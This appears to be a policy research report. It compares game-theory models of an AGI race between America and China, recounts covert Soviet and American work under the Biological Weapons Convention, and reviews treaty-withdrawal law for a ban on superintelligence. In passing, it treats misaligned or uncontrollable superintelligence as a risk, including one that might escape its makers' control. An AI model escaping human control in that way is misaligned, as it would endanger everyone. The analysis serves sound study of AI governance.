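Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for which game two countries are in. Each country develops AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which means spending less effort on reducing risk. One of them is certain to get there first. The formula has four quantities:

- *A* is the value of getting AGI first.
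- *B* is the value of getting it second.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival. It is less than a half.
- *c* is the cost of the added danger, which both countries bear if either accelerates.

Two countries moving at the same pace each have a 50 per cent chance of being first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance by 0.5 − *x*, and being first instead of second is worth *A* − *B*. Racing is therefore the best choice, whatever the rival does, when

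(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.3. The left side is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6. America's expected scores are then:

| Outcome | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| America alone races | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both race | 5 | 4 |
| China alone races | 3.4 | 2.4 |

When *c* is 1, America gains by racing alone, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 2, America prefers mutual restraint, so it is a trust dilemma, but America should still hold back only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that China will. In this example the confidence America needs is 1.6 divided by *c*, so it falls to 40 per cent when *c* is 4 and 10 per cent when *c* is 16. It never reaches zero, because one country racing is enough to inflict the full harm on both. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the danger might be greater if both countries raced, which would make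 holding back alone more worthwhile.

Sharing the benefits of AGI could also reduce the incentive to race. If the loser expected a payoff of 6 instead of 2, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.8, and a cost of 1 would be enough to make mutual restraint stable. The offers Aschenbrenner and Amodei had in mind would come mainly after an American victory, but an offer can affect China's decision whether to race only if China believes it beforehand.

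In this model, a state that holds back still develops AGI at a normal pace, so the model is better evidence about an agreement to slow down than about a ban.

### Choosing again each round

In practice countries can revise their choices, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race in rounds. AGI fails to arrive in any given round with probability *p*, and the countries meanwhile earn interim returns, such as profits from weaker AI. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

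((1 − *p*)/*p*) × [(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*] < *R*

where *R* is how much more a country earns per round under mutual restraint than by racing alone. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round and *c* is 2, the left side is about −0.04. Restraint therefore breaks down if racing alone earns just 0.04 more per round. When AGI seems far away, ordinary commercial profit can matter more than the catastrophe.

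Restraint is easier to sustain if countries can respond to each other's past behaviour. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, after which both race for good. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with *c* at 1 and assuming the interim returns are always equal, a country that keeps the agreement expects a payoff of 6. A country that breaks it gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round and otherwise 5, because the rival then races too. Breaking the agreement is the better choice only if AGI has more than a 62.5 per cent chance of arriving before the rival reacts.

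If a country had a 10 per cent chance of success in each round, it would expect to gain from racing only if it could do so secretly for at least ten rounds. An agreement is therefore possible even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided that inspectors or spies would probably discover cheating before it succeeded.

### A choice between building and not building

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher's August 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, considers an agreement not to build superintelligence at all. It responds to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI because a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. Ash therefore thought deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom was "well north of 50%".

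Let *q* be the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Winning the race with a controlled system is worth *W*, and a catastrophe is worth *D*, a negative number. If neither country builds it, both get 0.

Suppose China holds back. America gets 0 by holding back too, and by building it gets

(1 − *q*)*W* − *q*|*D*|

Holding back is better when this is below 0, that is, when *q*|*D*| is greater than (1 − *q*)*W*. Moving all the terms in *q* to one side gives the crossover:

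*q* > *W*/(*W* + |*D*|)

The crossover is 50 per cent, Ash's figure, if a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good. It falls to 10 per cent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose China builds. The risk of catastrophe is *q* whether or not America joins in, but joining gives America an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat. Racing is therefore the best reply to racing unless catastrophe is certain. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the crossover and a trust dilemma above it. The essay compares this with a wartime worry that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If that danger had been large enough, each side would have wanted to hold back if it was sure the other would too.

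The crossover does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, so fear of Chinese domination cannot turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. But it does mean America must be more confident that China will hold back before doing so itself. Suppose *q* is 20 per cent and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If domination is only as bad as winning is good, America should hold back once it is 44 per cent sure that China will. If domination is as bad as a catastrophe, America needs to be 80 per cent sure.

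The essay is weakest on whose estimates to use. It relies partly on those of company heads such as Amodei and Musk, who have put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more. One reader replied that superintelligence might save a leader from dying of old age, which would make winning far more valuable to them. The author doubted that government leaders think this way, but accepted that company heads might.

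Governments may also disagree about *q*. Trump has said that the feared accidents "won't happen", which puts him in a prisoner's dilemma even if Xi is in a trust dilemma. America would then race, and China's best reply would be to race too. A single government that dismisses the danger can therefore prevent an agreement.

### A leader and a follower

In both of those models, a country that holds back alone does not reduce the risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption and also allows one country to have a lead.

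Each state chooses a safety level *s*, the chance that its superintelligence will be safe if it wins. Pausing gives a safety level of 1. Racing gives 0.85, and so a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, which they base on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs *C*. A safe defeat is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is now the winner's advantage, running from 0, when losing is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. Writing sᵣ for the rival's safety level, a state's expected value is:

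P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [sᵣ(1 − *W*) − (1 − sᵣ)*C*]

A state's chance of winning depends on how far ahead it is, whether it pauses, and how uncertain the technology is (σ). When σ is low, a small advantage almost decides the race. If two states are equally capable, σ is 0.1 and *W* is 1, a state that races against a paused rival wins about 82 per cent of the time, and the paused state still wins about 18 per cent.

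If both states pause, each expects 0.5. A state that races against a paused rival expects 0.695 − 0.1226*C*, which falls below 0.5 once *C* reaches about 1.6, so mutual pausing is stable from that point. Against a rival that races, a state expects 0.1824 − 0.1226*C* if it pauses and 0.425 − 0.15*C* if it races. Pausing is better once *C* reaches about 8.9, because a paused state sometimes wins, and when it does, it wins safely.

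Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds":

| World | Stable outcome | Range of *C* for equally capable states |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both pause, or both race | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Requires a lead |

The last of these is a warning for a country that is ahead, because a lead makes it easier for that country to stop but gives its rival more reason to continue. Suppose America has a 90 per cent chance of winning when both countries do the same thing. By the paper's formulas, once *C* reached about 1, America would pause even if China kept racing, but China would not join the pause until *C* reached about 3.7. If *C* were 2, America would pause and China would race, raising China's chance of winning from 10 per cent to 33.

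Smaller stakes and greater uncertainty both make racing less attractive. Between equally capable states, cutting the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. Keeping the advantage at 1 but doubling the uncertainty, σ, to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then improves a state's chances by less.

The thresholds probably make a ban look more attractive than it would be, because a mutual pause in this model still ends with one side winning the race and getting a perfectly safe superintelligence. Under an indefinite ban, neither side would get one. If leaders thought such a ban was no better than losing to a rival whose superintelligence was safe, which is an extreme assumption, the threshold for mutual restraint would rise from 1.6 to about 5.7.

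Roussel and colleagues also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, so a stable moratorium may be closer than people assume. Most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024: open letters, the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, and new government safety institutes. Trump rejected joint safety work in October 2026, which is evidence against their argument, and his view of *C* affects American policy more than researchers' views do.

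### When the race is already under way

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion. Tan thinks the RAND model describes the time before a race begins, and instead models the moment when a state must either deploy AGI or let its rival do so first. If the AGI is misaligned, both states suffer the same catastrophe whoever deploys it. The catastrophe therefore doesn't affect the state's choice, which depends only on the prize and the expense of deployment.

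Suppose the AGI has an even chance of being safe, deploying it costs 1, and each state would lose 10 in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, a state that fears coming second deploys once the prize is worth 2, but the prize must be worth 12 to cover the expected losses. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", where states deploy although they expect to end up worse off. A larger catastrophe widens this region without deterring any state.

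The mathematics is sound, but the cancellation depends on assuming that if one state waits, the other deploys anyway at the same risk, so neither state can choose an outcome in which nobody deploys. Tan's model therefore helps explain what a state should do if premise 1 is true, but it gives no reason to believe the premise. Roussel's model gives the same result if a paused state has no chance of winning, because the threshold of 8.9 then rises without limit.

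Tan also models the defensive argument directly. A state that thinks itself safer than its rival has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". It equals the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the difference between the two states' chances of success. In the example, a state that thought its own AGI 10 percentage points more likely to be safe would have a premium of 1. That covers the whole expense, so the state would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing. The states that most fear a catastrophe are therefore the most eager to deploy first, provided each trusts its own engineers more than its rival's.

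### If the rival is less careful

In the RAND, LessWrong and Roussel models, the two sides are equally safe when they race. Advocates of the defensive argument deny this. The following extension of Roussel's model is original to this report.

Let *s* be the state's own safety level when it races and sᵣ its rival's. Let *P* be the state's chance of winning if both race, and Pˢ its chance if it pauses while the rival races. These chances stay fixed when sᵣ changes. Suppose also that the rival will race whatever the state does. The total risk of catastrophe is:

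- if the state races: *P*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *P*)(1 − sᵣ)
- if the state pauses: (1 − Pˢ)(1 − sᵣ)

Racing carries the lower risk when

(*P* − Pˢ)(1 − sᵣ) > *P*(1 − *s*)

The left side is the danger that racing removes by letting the state win in some cases where the rival would have won. The right side is the danger that the state adds whenever it wins by racing, including when it would have won safely while paused. When the inequality holds, the more a state fears catastrophe, the more reason it has to race.

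For equally capable states with σ at 0.1, *P* is 0.5 and Pˢ is about 0.18. The rival then has to be about 1.6 times as risky. If the state's own project has a 15 per cent risk, the rival's must be above about 24 per cent. With *W* at 1, the results are:

| Rival's risk if it wins | Total risk if the state races | Total risk if it pauses | State pauses once *C* reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 12.3% | 8.9 |
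| 20% | 17.5% | 16.4% | 21 |
| 30% | 22.5% | 24.5% | Never |

This supports the defensive argument. Against a rival that is certain to race and much more careless, a state may be right to race, however much it fears catastrophe. How careless the rival must be depends on how much the state loses by pausing. If a paused state has no chance of winning, any safety advantage over the rival is enough to justify racing. If σ is 0.2, the state loses less by pausing, and the rival must be about 2.8 times as risky as the state.

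In the last row, however, racing lowers the total risk by only 2 percentage points. If carelessness also made the rival faster, as in the 2016 model of cutting corners, the state would win less often and the reduction would be about 1.3 points.

### If the rival would pause too

The conclusion reverses if the rival would pause when the state does. In this model, a mutual pause carries no risk of catastrophe, however careless the rival would have been in a race. If the state races and the rival follows, the rival's carelessness adds to the danger. That carelessness is therefore a reason for the state to pause, although it favors racing when the rival would race regardless.

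A government will usually be unsure which kind of rival it faces. Suppose the rival's risk is 30 per cent and the rival will certainly race if the state does. Racing then carries a total risk of 22.5 per cent. Pausing carries a risk of 24.5 per cent if the rival races anyway, and none if the rival pauses too. A state that cares only about avoiding catastrophe should therefore race only if the chance that the rival pauses in response is below about 8 per cent. This threshold would be 25 per cent if pausing gave up all chance of winning. The threshold is also higher for a state that cares more about winning. With *C* at 2 and the other figures unchanged, it is about 35 per cent.

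The evidence on China's intentions does not support that much certainty, least of all about a joint agreement. An advocate who rejects such an agreement on safety grounds therefore needs strong evidence that China would break it, as well as evidence that Chinese laboratories are careless.

China can make the same calculation about America. Each country might believe that the other is twice as careless and certain to race. Both would then race, although at least one would be wrong about which country is more careless. Tan connects this with the "unilateralist's curse", in which any one of several well-meaning parties could take a risky step that affects everyone, and the most optimistic one takes it.

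### What a single choice between two players leaves out

A country that chooses only once cannot watch what its rival does and respond. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor also stopped. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

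Economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examined this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026). In their model, two firms develop a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain point, because the first to stop there knows that its rival will then want to stop too. If each finds out only after a long enough delay, both may continue until there is a disaster.

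Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm suspect that its rival is a fanatic who will never stop. When trust is low, rational firms race until there is a disaster. When it is moderate, they may stop at once or never. When it is high, they almost always stop eventually. Faster detection can make things worse at moderate levels of trust, because each firm would rather wait for the other to stop first. Once detection is fast enough, stopping first becomes safe again. This complicates the case for better monitoring, since a modest improvement might encourage each country to wait for the other to stop.

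A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), lets the firms slow down and speed up at will. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and the danger grows as the most advanced system gets further ahead of it. When the danger is low, both firms race. When it is moderate, they may race or pace themselves, and when it is high, only pacing is stable. A pacing firm that is ahead stops at a chosen distance beyond what is safe and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. Firms that are tied can advance in step with safety research.

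Fudenberg and Koh's result is more hopeful than those of the RAND and LessWrong models, in which mutual racing remains stable however large the catastrophe. In their model, a firm that pauses can count on its rival also wanting to avoid a disaster. However, the firms care only about profit, and neither fears that the other will conquer it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might extend to America and China, but a government that feared domination would probably find pausing harder. They also find that hidden progress makes pacing less stable, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

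*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that share a fixed pool of resources and must choose between speed and safety. When there are more firms, they put more of the pool into speed. Beyond a critical number, firms race even though each would expect achieving AGI to leave it worse off. An agreement between two governments would therefore have to restrain several companies in each country.

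Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds sabotage to the choices of racing and holding back, and finds that America and China would sabotage each other although both economies would grow most if they cooperated. In Root's model, new weapons, pre-emptive strikes and repeated play all make the rivalry less stable. But repeated play could help countries cooperate in the RAND model, so its benefit depends on what countries can do to each other between rounds. Root also finds that cooperation becomes possible when existential risks accumulate over time.

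Being second might also be better than it is in these models. Abraham and colleagues note that a follower could benefit from the leader's work. If getting AGI second were worth more than getting it first, neither country would have reason to hurry. China's apparent strategy of following closely and spreading AI through its economy would make sense if it believed this.

Finally, countries do not make decisions as single, calculating players. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president's party has to win elections every four years, so it may favour policies that look good in the short term over those that serve the country best. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that human players developed AI less safely when they fell behind, which suggests that the country losing a race may be the one most likely to abandon its precautions.

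## How "defensive" programmes fared under the ban on biological weapons

When a race lasts many rounds, an agreement to hold back can survive if each country would probably discover the other's cheating in time. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975, gave governments almost no way to detect cheating. Under the treaty, much research is also legal or illegal depending on its purpose, so a government that breaks it can claim to be protecting itself. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, while telling its scientists that the Americans were cheating. The United States had in fact given up its weapons, but it later carried out secret defensive projects that some of its own officials thought illegal.

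### A ban that depends on purpose

Article I bars parties from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological agents or toxins unless "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" justify the type and amount. It also bars them from having weapons or equipment designed to use such agents or toxins "for hostile purposes or in armed ...". The ban on agents could hardly be absolute, because scientists need dangerous organisms to develop vaccines and treatments.

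Britain's draft of the treaty would also have banned research aimed at producing weapons and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. A government that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now.

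Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, studied in 1970 whether anyone could tell offensive biological research from defensive. He concluded that it was perhaps possible, but that the judgement depended largely on what one already knew or suspected about the country's whole programme. He concedes in *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* that this is circular. President Nixon's order of November 1969, which ended the American weapons programme, allowed research into "offensive aspects" needed to develop defences. Leitenberg asks how the United States can then judge that another country's research is offensive, and finds that nobody has given a clear answer.

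### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that, according to one of its scientists, the military considered closing it. Then the leadership expanded it enormously. Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval to the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and tens of thousands of people, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that the government presented as civilian. Soviet leaders could have lawfully withdrawn from the treaty with three months' notice, but they stayed in and lied about the programme.

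Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist in biological weapons, wrote the standard history of the programme (2012), using interviews with about a dozen former Soviet scientists and some Central Committee papers. Any account of Soviet motives is still partly guesswork. In a later study of the decision to expand, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) warns that the military's records remain closed and that the scientists who talked were not cleared to know about top-level decisions.

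All the former weapons scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed had to attend briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service, which told them that the United States was working on offensive weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Some found this a crude appeal to patriotism. Zilinskas thinks that others, particularly in the military, may have believed it.

In August 1972 the Soviet health minister led a visit to former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres, and complained that the visit was superficial. The Soviet theory was that the Americans had closed their military laboratories and moved the work to universities and companies, which no tour of a closed laboratory could disprove. Soviet officers may also have misread American publications, such as a speculative article about future biological weapons that appeared in a military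 journal in 1970. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have meant official approval.

The heads of the intelligence services had the least reason to believe the theory because, Zilinskas reasons, they must have seen raw reports showing that the Americans had stopped. But military intelligence often exaggerated American strength to help generals get money for weapons. Two other men could use an American threat to argue for biological weapons, whether or not they believed in it. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money for modern genetics, in which Soviet science was far behind. He supposedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". The quotation may be invented, but most of the interviewed scientists agreed that he was the most influential advocate of the expansion.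 General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the old programme, had to defend it against officers who saw little use for biological weapons alongside nuclear ones.

The belief was probably sincere among some of the scientists and officers who had heard little else, but much less so at the top. There were other motives too. Several scientists thought the weapons were mainly for use against China, and the military wanted to match any new American technology.

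This history supports premise 1, that a rival will build the weapon even if one's own country does not. The Soviet Union expanded its programme after the United States stopped its own. But stopping did the United States little harm, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons.

### What American deception may have contributed

The United States had made its own halt harder to believe. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement in 1969, they used a double agent to suggest that a secret offensive programme was continuing. According to Leitenberg, the National Security Council and the CIA found out about this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. Garthoff (2000) asked in *Polyakov's Run* whether American intelligence had been "a little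 too clever".

Historians disagree about the deception's effect, and Leitenberg's own statements differ in emphasis. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the 2012 book and quotes it as calling the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the book also suggested that the deception might have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress, based on interviews with former officials and managers of the programme, that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He added that Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme, and that he had found no mention of the deception in the Central Committee papers he had seen.

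Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, so what they leave out shows little about 1971. A secret Soviet decree of August 1967, which Garthoff traced through an archive index, is better evidence for Leitenberg's later view. It called for Soviet preparations to match American chemical and biological work, when the American weapons programme was real. The deception probably strengthened a belief that many officials already held and may have enlarged part of the programme, but nobody has shown that it caused the decision to cheat.

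### Keeping up the lie

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed tainted meat. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal papers on how officials handled the secrecy around the biological weapons programme in its last years. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed giving the Americans a little information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict earlier claims that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons, and the ministry gave way the next day. That May, a Politburo member sent President Mikhail Gorbachev a misleading account of the programme. Leitenberg says Gorbachev certainly knew the programme existed but repeatedly denied it to American and British leaders.

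Soviet officials used the claim of American cheating mainly at home. In August 1990 the foreign minister's prepared answer to the Americans was "We have no biological weapons". He could not have cited American cheating as an excuse without admitting that a Soviet programme existed. A safety claim can therefore matter inside a covert project by persuading people to take part, even if the government never makes it in public.

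### The trilateral process

Western governments had suspected a Soviet programme since the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and by the mid-1980s they had a good deal of intelligence about it. They acted only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the Biopreparat institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. The United States and Britain protested in May 1990, and their experts visited four Soviet sites in January 1991. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, wrote in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that long negotiations had given the Soviet side time to clean up and prepare cover stories. Officials kept the visitors out of some rooms by claiming a quarantine, and contradicted staff who had said too much.

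The Soviet side asked for visits in return. In December 1991 its experts saw the decaying remains of the old American programme and claimed that the United States was keeping it in reserve. One of them, Kanatjan Alibekov, later moved to the United States and confirmed that the Soviet side had deceived its visitors.

Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. That September Russia, the United States and Britain signed a joint statement, usually called the Trilateral Agreement, which provided for visits to civilian sites at any time and, after further talks, to military ones. American and British experts visited four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, including one they had already seen in 1991. Russian experts visited three American sites and one British one. The governments then tried to agree rules for visiting military laboratories but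 failed. The Russian foreign minister sent the last letter in April 1996 and received no reply.

Kelly mainly blamed Russia, which would not give a full account of its past work or open its military sites. Yeltsin had promised to dismiss the officers who ran the programme, but they kept their jobs. Kelly also thought reciprocity had damaged the process. The Americans and British had wanted to investigate a known violator, but Russia turned the visits into an exchange between equals and made accusations of its own. Violations were also hard to prove because every site visited in Russia could serve peaceful or military purposes. The visits confirmed much of what Pasechnik had reported, but nobody found conclusive physical proof. Western leaders also had more urgent business with Russia and gradually lost interest.

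During the return visits to America, the drug company Pfizer feared for its commercial secrets and admitted the Russians only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the industry's reaction contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the treaty.

### The American projects disclosed in 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times disclosed three secret American projects. Miller, Engelberg and Broad (2001), in *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits*, reported that the government had started them to understand what an enemy might do:

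- In Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the CIA built and tested a model of a Soviet biological bomb. It had heard that at least one country was trying to buy such bombs, and had failed to obtain one itself.
- In the project known as Bacchus, Pentagon experts built a small production plant from equipment on open sale, to show how easily terrorists or a hostile state could do so.
- As part of Project Jefferson, the Defense Intelligence Agency planned to recreate a modified form of anthrax that Russian scientists had described, to check whether the American vaccine worked against it. Russia had promised a sample but never sent one.

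The CIA and the Pentagon used harmless substitutes in the tests of the bomb and the plant, and the model bomb lacked parts it needed to work. CIA lawyers concluded that Clear Vision was legal because its purpose was defensive, and a review led by a White House lawyer reached the same conclusion. After the tests, a State Department official argued that the treaty forbids developing even a partial model of a weapon, whatever the reason. Another official said, "A bomb is a bomb is a bomb." The CIA disagreed, but ended the project in 2000.

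The treaty's wording partly supports both sides. Article I exempts protective purposes in its clause on agents but not in its clause on weapons, which favours the State Department official. But the weapons clause covers only equipment designed for hostile purposes or armed conflict, and the CIA could say that it had designed its model for neither.

Some officials admitted that Washington would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had done all three things at once. No one in the American government had a full view of them. The Pentagon had not told the White House about its plant, and nobody had briefed President Clinton. James Leonard, who had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, called the work "foolish, but not illegal". He thought such research could be justified, but that governments should do it openly, because openness is evidence of good intentions.

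### The effect on trust

Brugger reported in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* that other governments reacted surprisingly little to the disclosure. The attacks of 11 September came a week later, the anthrax letters followed, and attention turned to terrorism. There is no public evidence that any country started a weapons programme because of the American projects.

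The secrecy did more visible damage to verification. In July 2001 the United States had rejected the draft protocol, which would have required countries to declare some of their defensive research sites and open them to inspectors. Officials told the Times that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason. The American negotiator gave another reason, saying that the traditional approach to arms control was "not a workable structure for biological weapons" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). His objection had some merit, given what had happened in Russia. But the United States had also left the disputed projects out of its yearly declarations under the treaty, according to diplomats cited in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002).

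At a treaty conference that November, American officials publicly accused several countries of cheating. Less than two hours before the conference was due to close, they demanded an end to the body that had been negotiating the protocol, and the conference broke up without agreement. Rissanen observes that the accusations strengthened the case for inspections, which could have tested whether they were true.

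A government can judge another's purpose on very little evidence, as the United States did when it accused Cuba in 2002. John Bolton, a senior American official, said that Cuba had "at least a limited offensive" research effort, but gave no evidence. In 2004 he repeated a version of the charge while conceding that the intelligence was "problematic". Leitenberg asked what distinguished the alleged Cuban experiments from America's own defensive ones.

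The accusations continue in both directions. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, and became the first country to use the treaty's procedure for complaining to the Security Council. Only China voted with it for an investigation. In April 2025 the US State Department reported that Russia and North Korea had offensive programmes, that Iran still intended to do offensive research, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns. China's military was using AI in some of that research, according to The Washington Times (2025). A working group on strengthening the treaty was still meeting in December 2026, when the UN Secretary-General told it that the treaty had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

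### What carries over to superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence would face the same difficulty if it made an exception for defensive or safety research. A laboratory might train a dangerously capable model to learn how to control it, or to find out what a rival could do with one. Much of its work would be the same as if it wanted the model for its power, and inspectors could not determine its purpose by counting chips and examining code. As with Clear Vision, a government's own lawyers would probably judge its project by its good intentions, while other countries would judge it by what it built.

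Secrecy would make this worse, though companies and governments would have respectable reasons for it. Anthropic redacted evidence from METR's review out of concern that competitors might learn from it, which resembles Pfizer's fears in 1994. Security agencies would also want to hide what they knew about a rival's weaknesses and their own. Each government could then cite the other's secret work to justify its own.

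The most discouraging part of this history is how long cheating can last. In the RAND model of a race in rounds, cheating is worthwhile if it can stay hidden for long enough. When Pasechnik defected, the Soviet programme had been breaking the treaty for over 14 years. Other governments had strong suspicions well before then but did not act on them.

However, biological weapons research is unusually easy to hide. Cross and Carus (2025), in *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon*, call it "almost indistinguishable" from civilian science and say that a small secret programme gives intelligence agencies little to detect. By contrast, training the most capable AI with the methods of 2026 takes enormous data centres, so a treaty could limit computing power without anyone having to establish a developer's purpose, at least until better algorithms reduce the hardware needed.

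The temptation to cheat would also be greater with superintelligence. Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries with biological weapons programmes since 1900, and no more than ten at one time, in the late 1970s. They think the number is low mainly because the weapons have been of little military use, and that this also made governments willing to ban them. Superintelligence would be extremely useful if it gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. A shared fear of losing control of it might offset some of the temptation. But the Soviet government continued its biological weapons programme even after the accident at Sverdlovsk killed its own citizens.

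The two bans would differ most in the consequences of a breach. A vaccine laboratory can keep small samples without being able to wage war, so the quantities a country holds are some guide to its intentions. A single superintelligence, whatever it was built for, might let its makers dominate others or might escape their control. The biological weapons treaty survived two decades of Soviet cheating because the cheating never gave the Soviet Union a decisive advantage, but a ban on superintelligence might not survive one successful covert project. Inspectors would therefore have to find such a project before it finished. An exemption that let governments build the forbidden system for protection would also be much more dangerous than the exemption in Article I.

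## When international law excuses breaking or leaving a treaty

Suppose the United States, China and other countries have promised by treaty not to build superintelligence, and one of them wants to build it anyway because it believes a rival is about to. Its lawyers could argue that the treaty no longer binds the country, because it has withdrawn or because another party's conduct has released it. They could also accept that the treaty still applies but argue that the circumstances excuse breaking it.

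The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, adopted in 1969, covers arguments for leaving a treaty. China is a party. The United States has never ratified it but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Excuses for breaching a treaty fall under the law of state responsibility. A UN body of legal experts set out the main ones in 2001, in articles that International Law Commission (2007) prints with a commentary. The articles are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Neither text has a special rule about safety, so a government would have to fit its safety claim into one of the existing grounds, six of which could plausibly apply.

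### Withdrawing to protect supreme interests

The easiest lawful way to leave a treaty is usually through its withdrawal clause. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave if it "decides that extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice and state what the events are. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against long-range missiles, had a similar clause with six months' notice. Because the party itself "decides", it does not have to prove its case to the others or get their consent.

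In December 2001 the United States gave notice under the ABM Treaty that it would withdraw. It said that other states and terrorist groups were seeking weapons of mass destruction, and that it had to develop defences the treaty forbade. It did not accuse Russia of cheating. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but did not dispute America's right to leave, and the treaty ended in June 2002. The next day Russia declared itself no longer bound by START II, an agreement to cut nuclear weapons.

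North Korea's departure from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was much less orderly. It gave notice in March 1993, after international inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium and asked to see two more sites. It cited American military exercises with South Korea and the inspectors' alleged bias. In June it suspended the notice, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, citing American threats. It claimed that it needed to wait only one more day because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It also said it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, but it tested one in October 2006. After the test, the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The other parties to the treaty have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

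A safety claim would be more likely to succeed under a withdrawal clause than under any other ground. A government could say that a rival's project, or even a rival's carelessness, had jeopardised its supreme interests, and its notice would be valid even if its evidence was weak. But it would have to announce its decision and then wait, while its rivals prepared projects of their own or considered an attack. This is presumably why the Soviet Union never used the withdrawal clause in the Biological Weapons Convention. Under the Vienna Convention, leaving also does not erase earlier breaches, so a state that worked on superintelligence in secret for two years and then gave notice would still be responsible for those two years.

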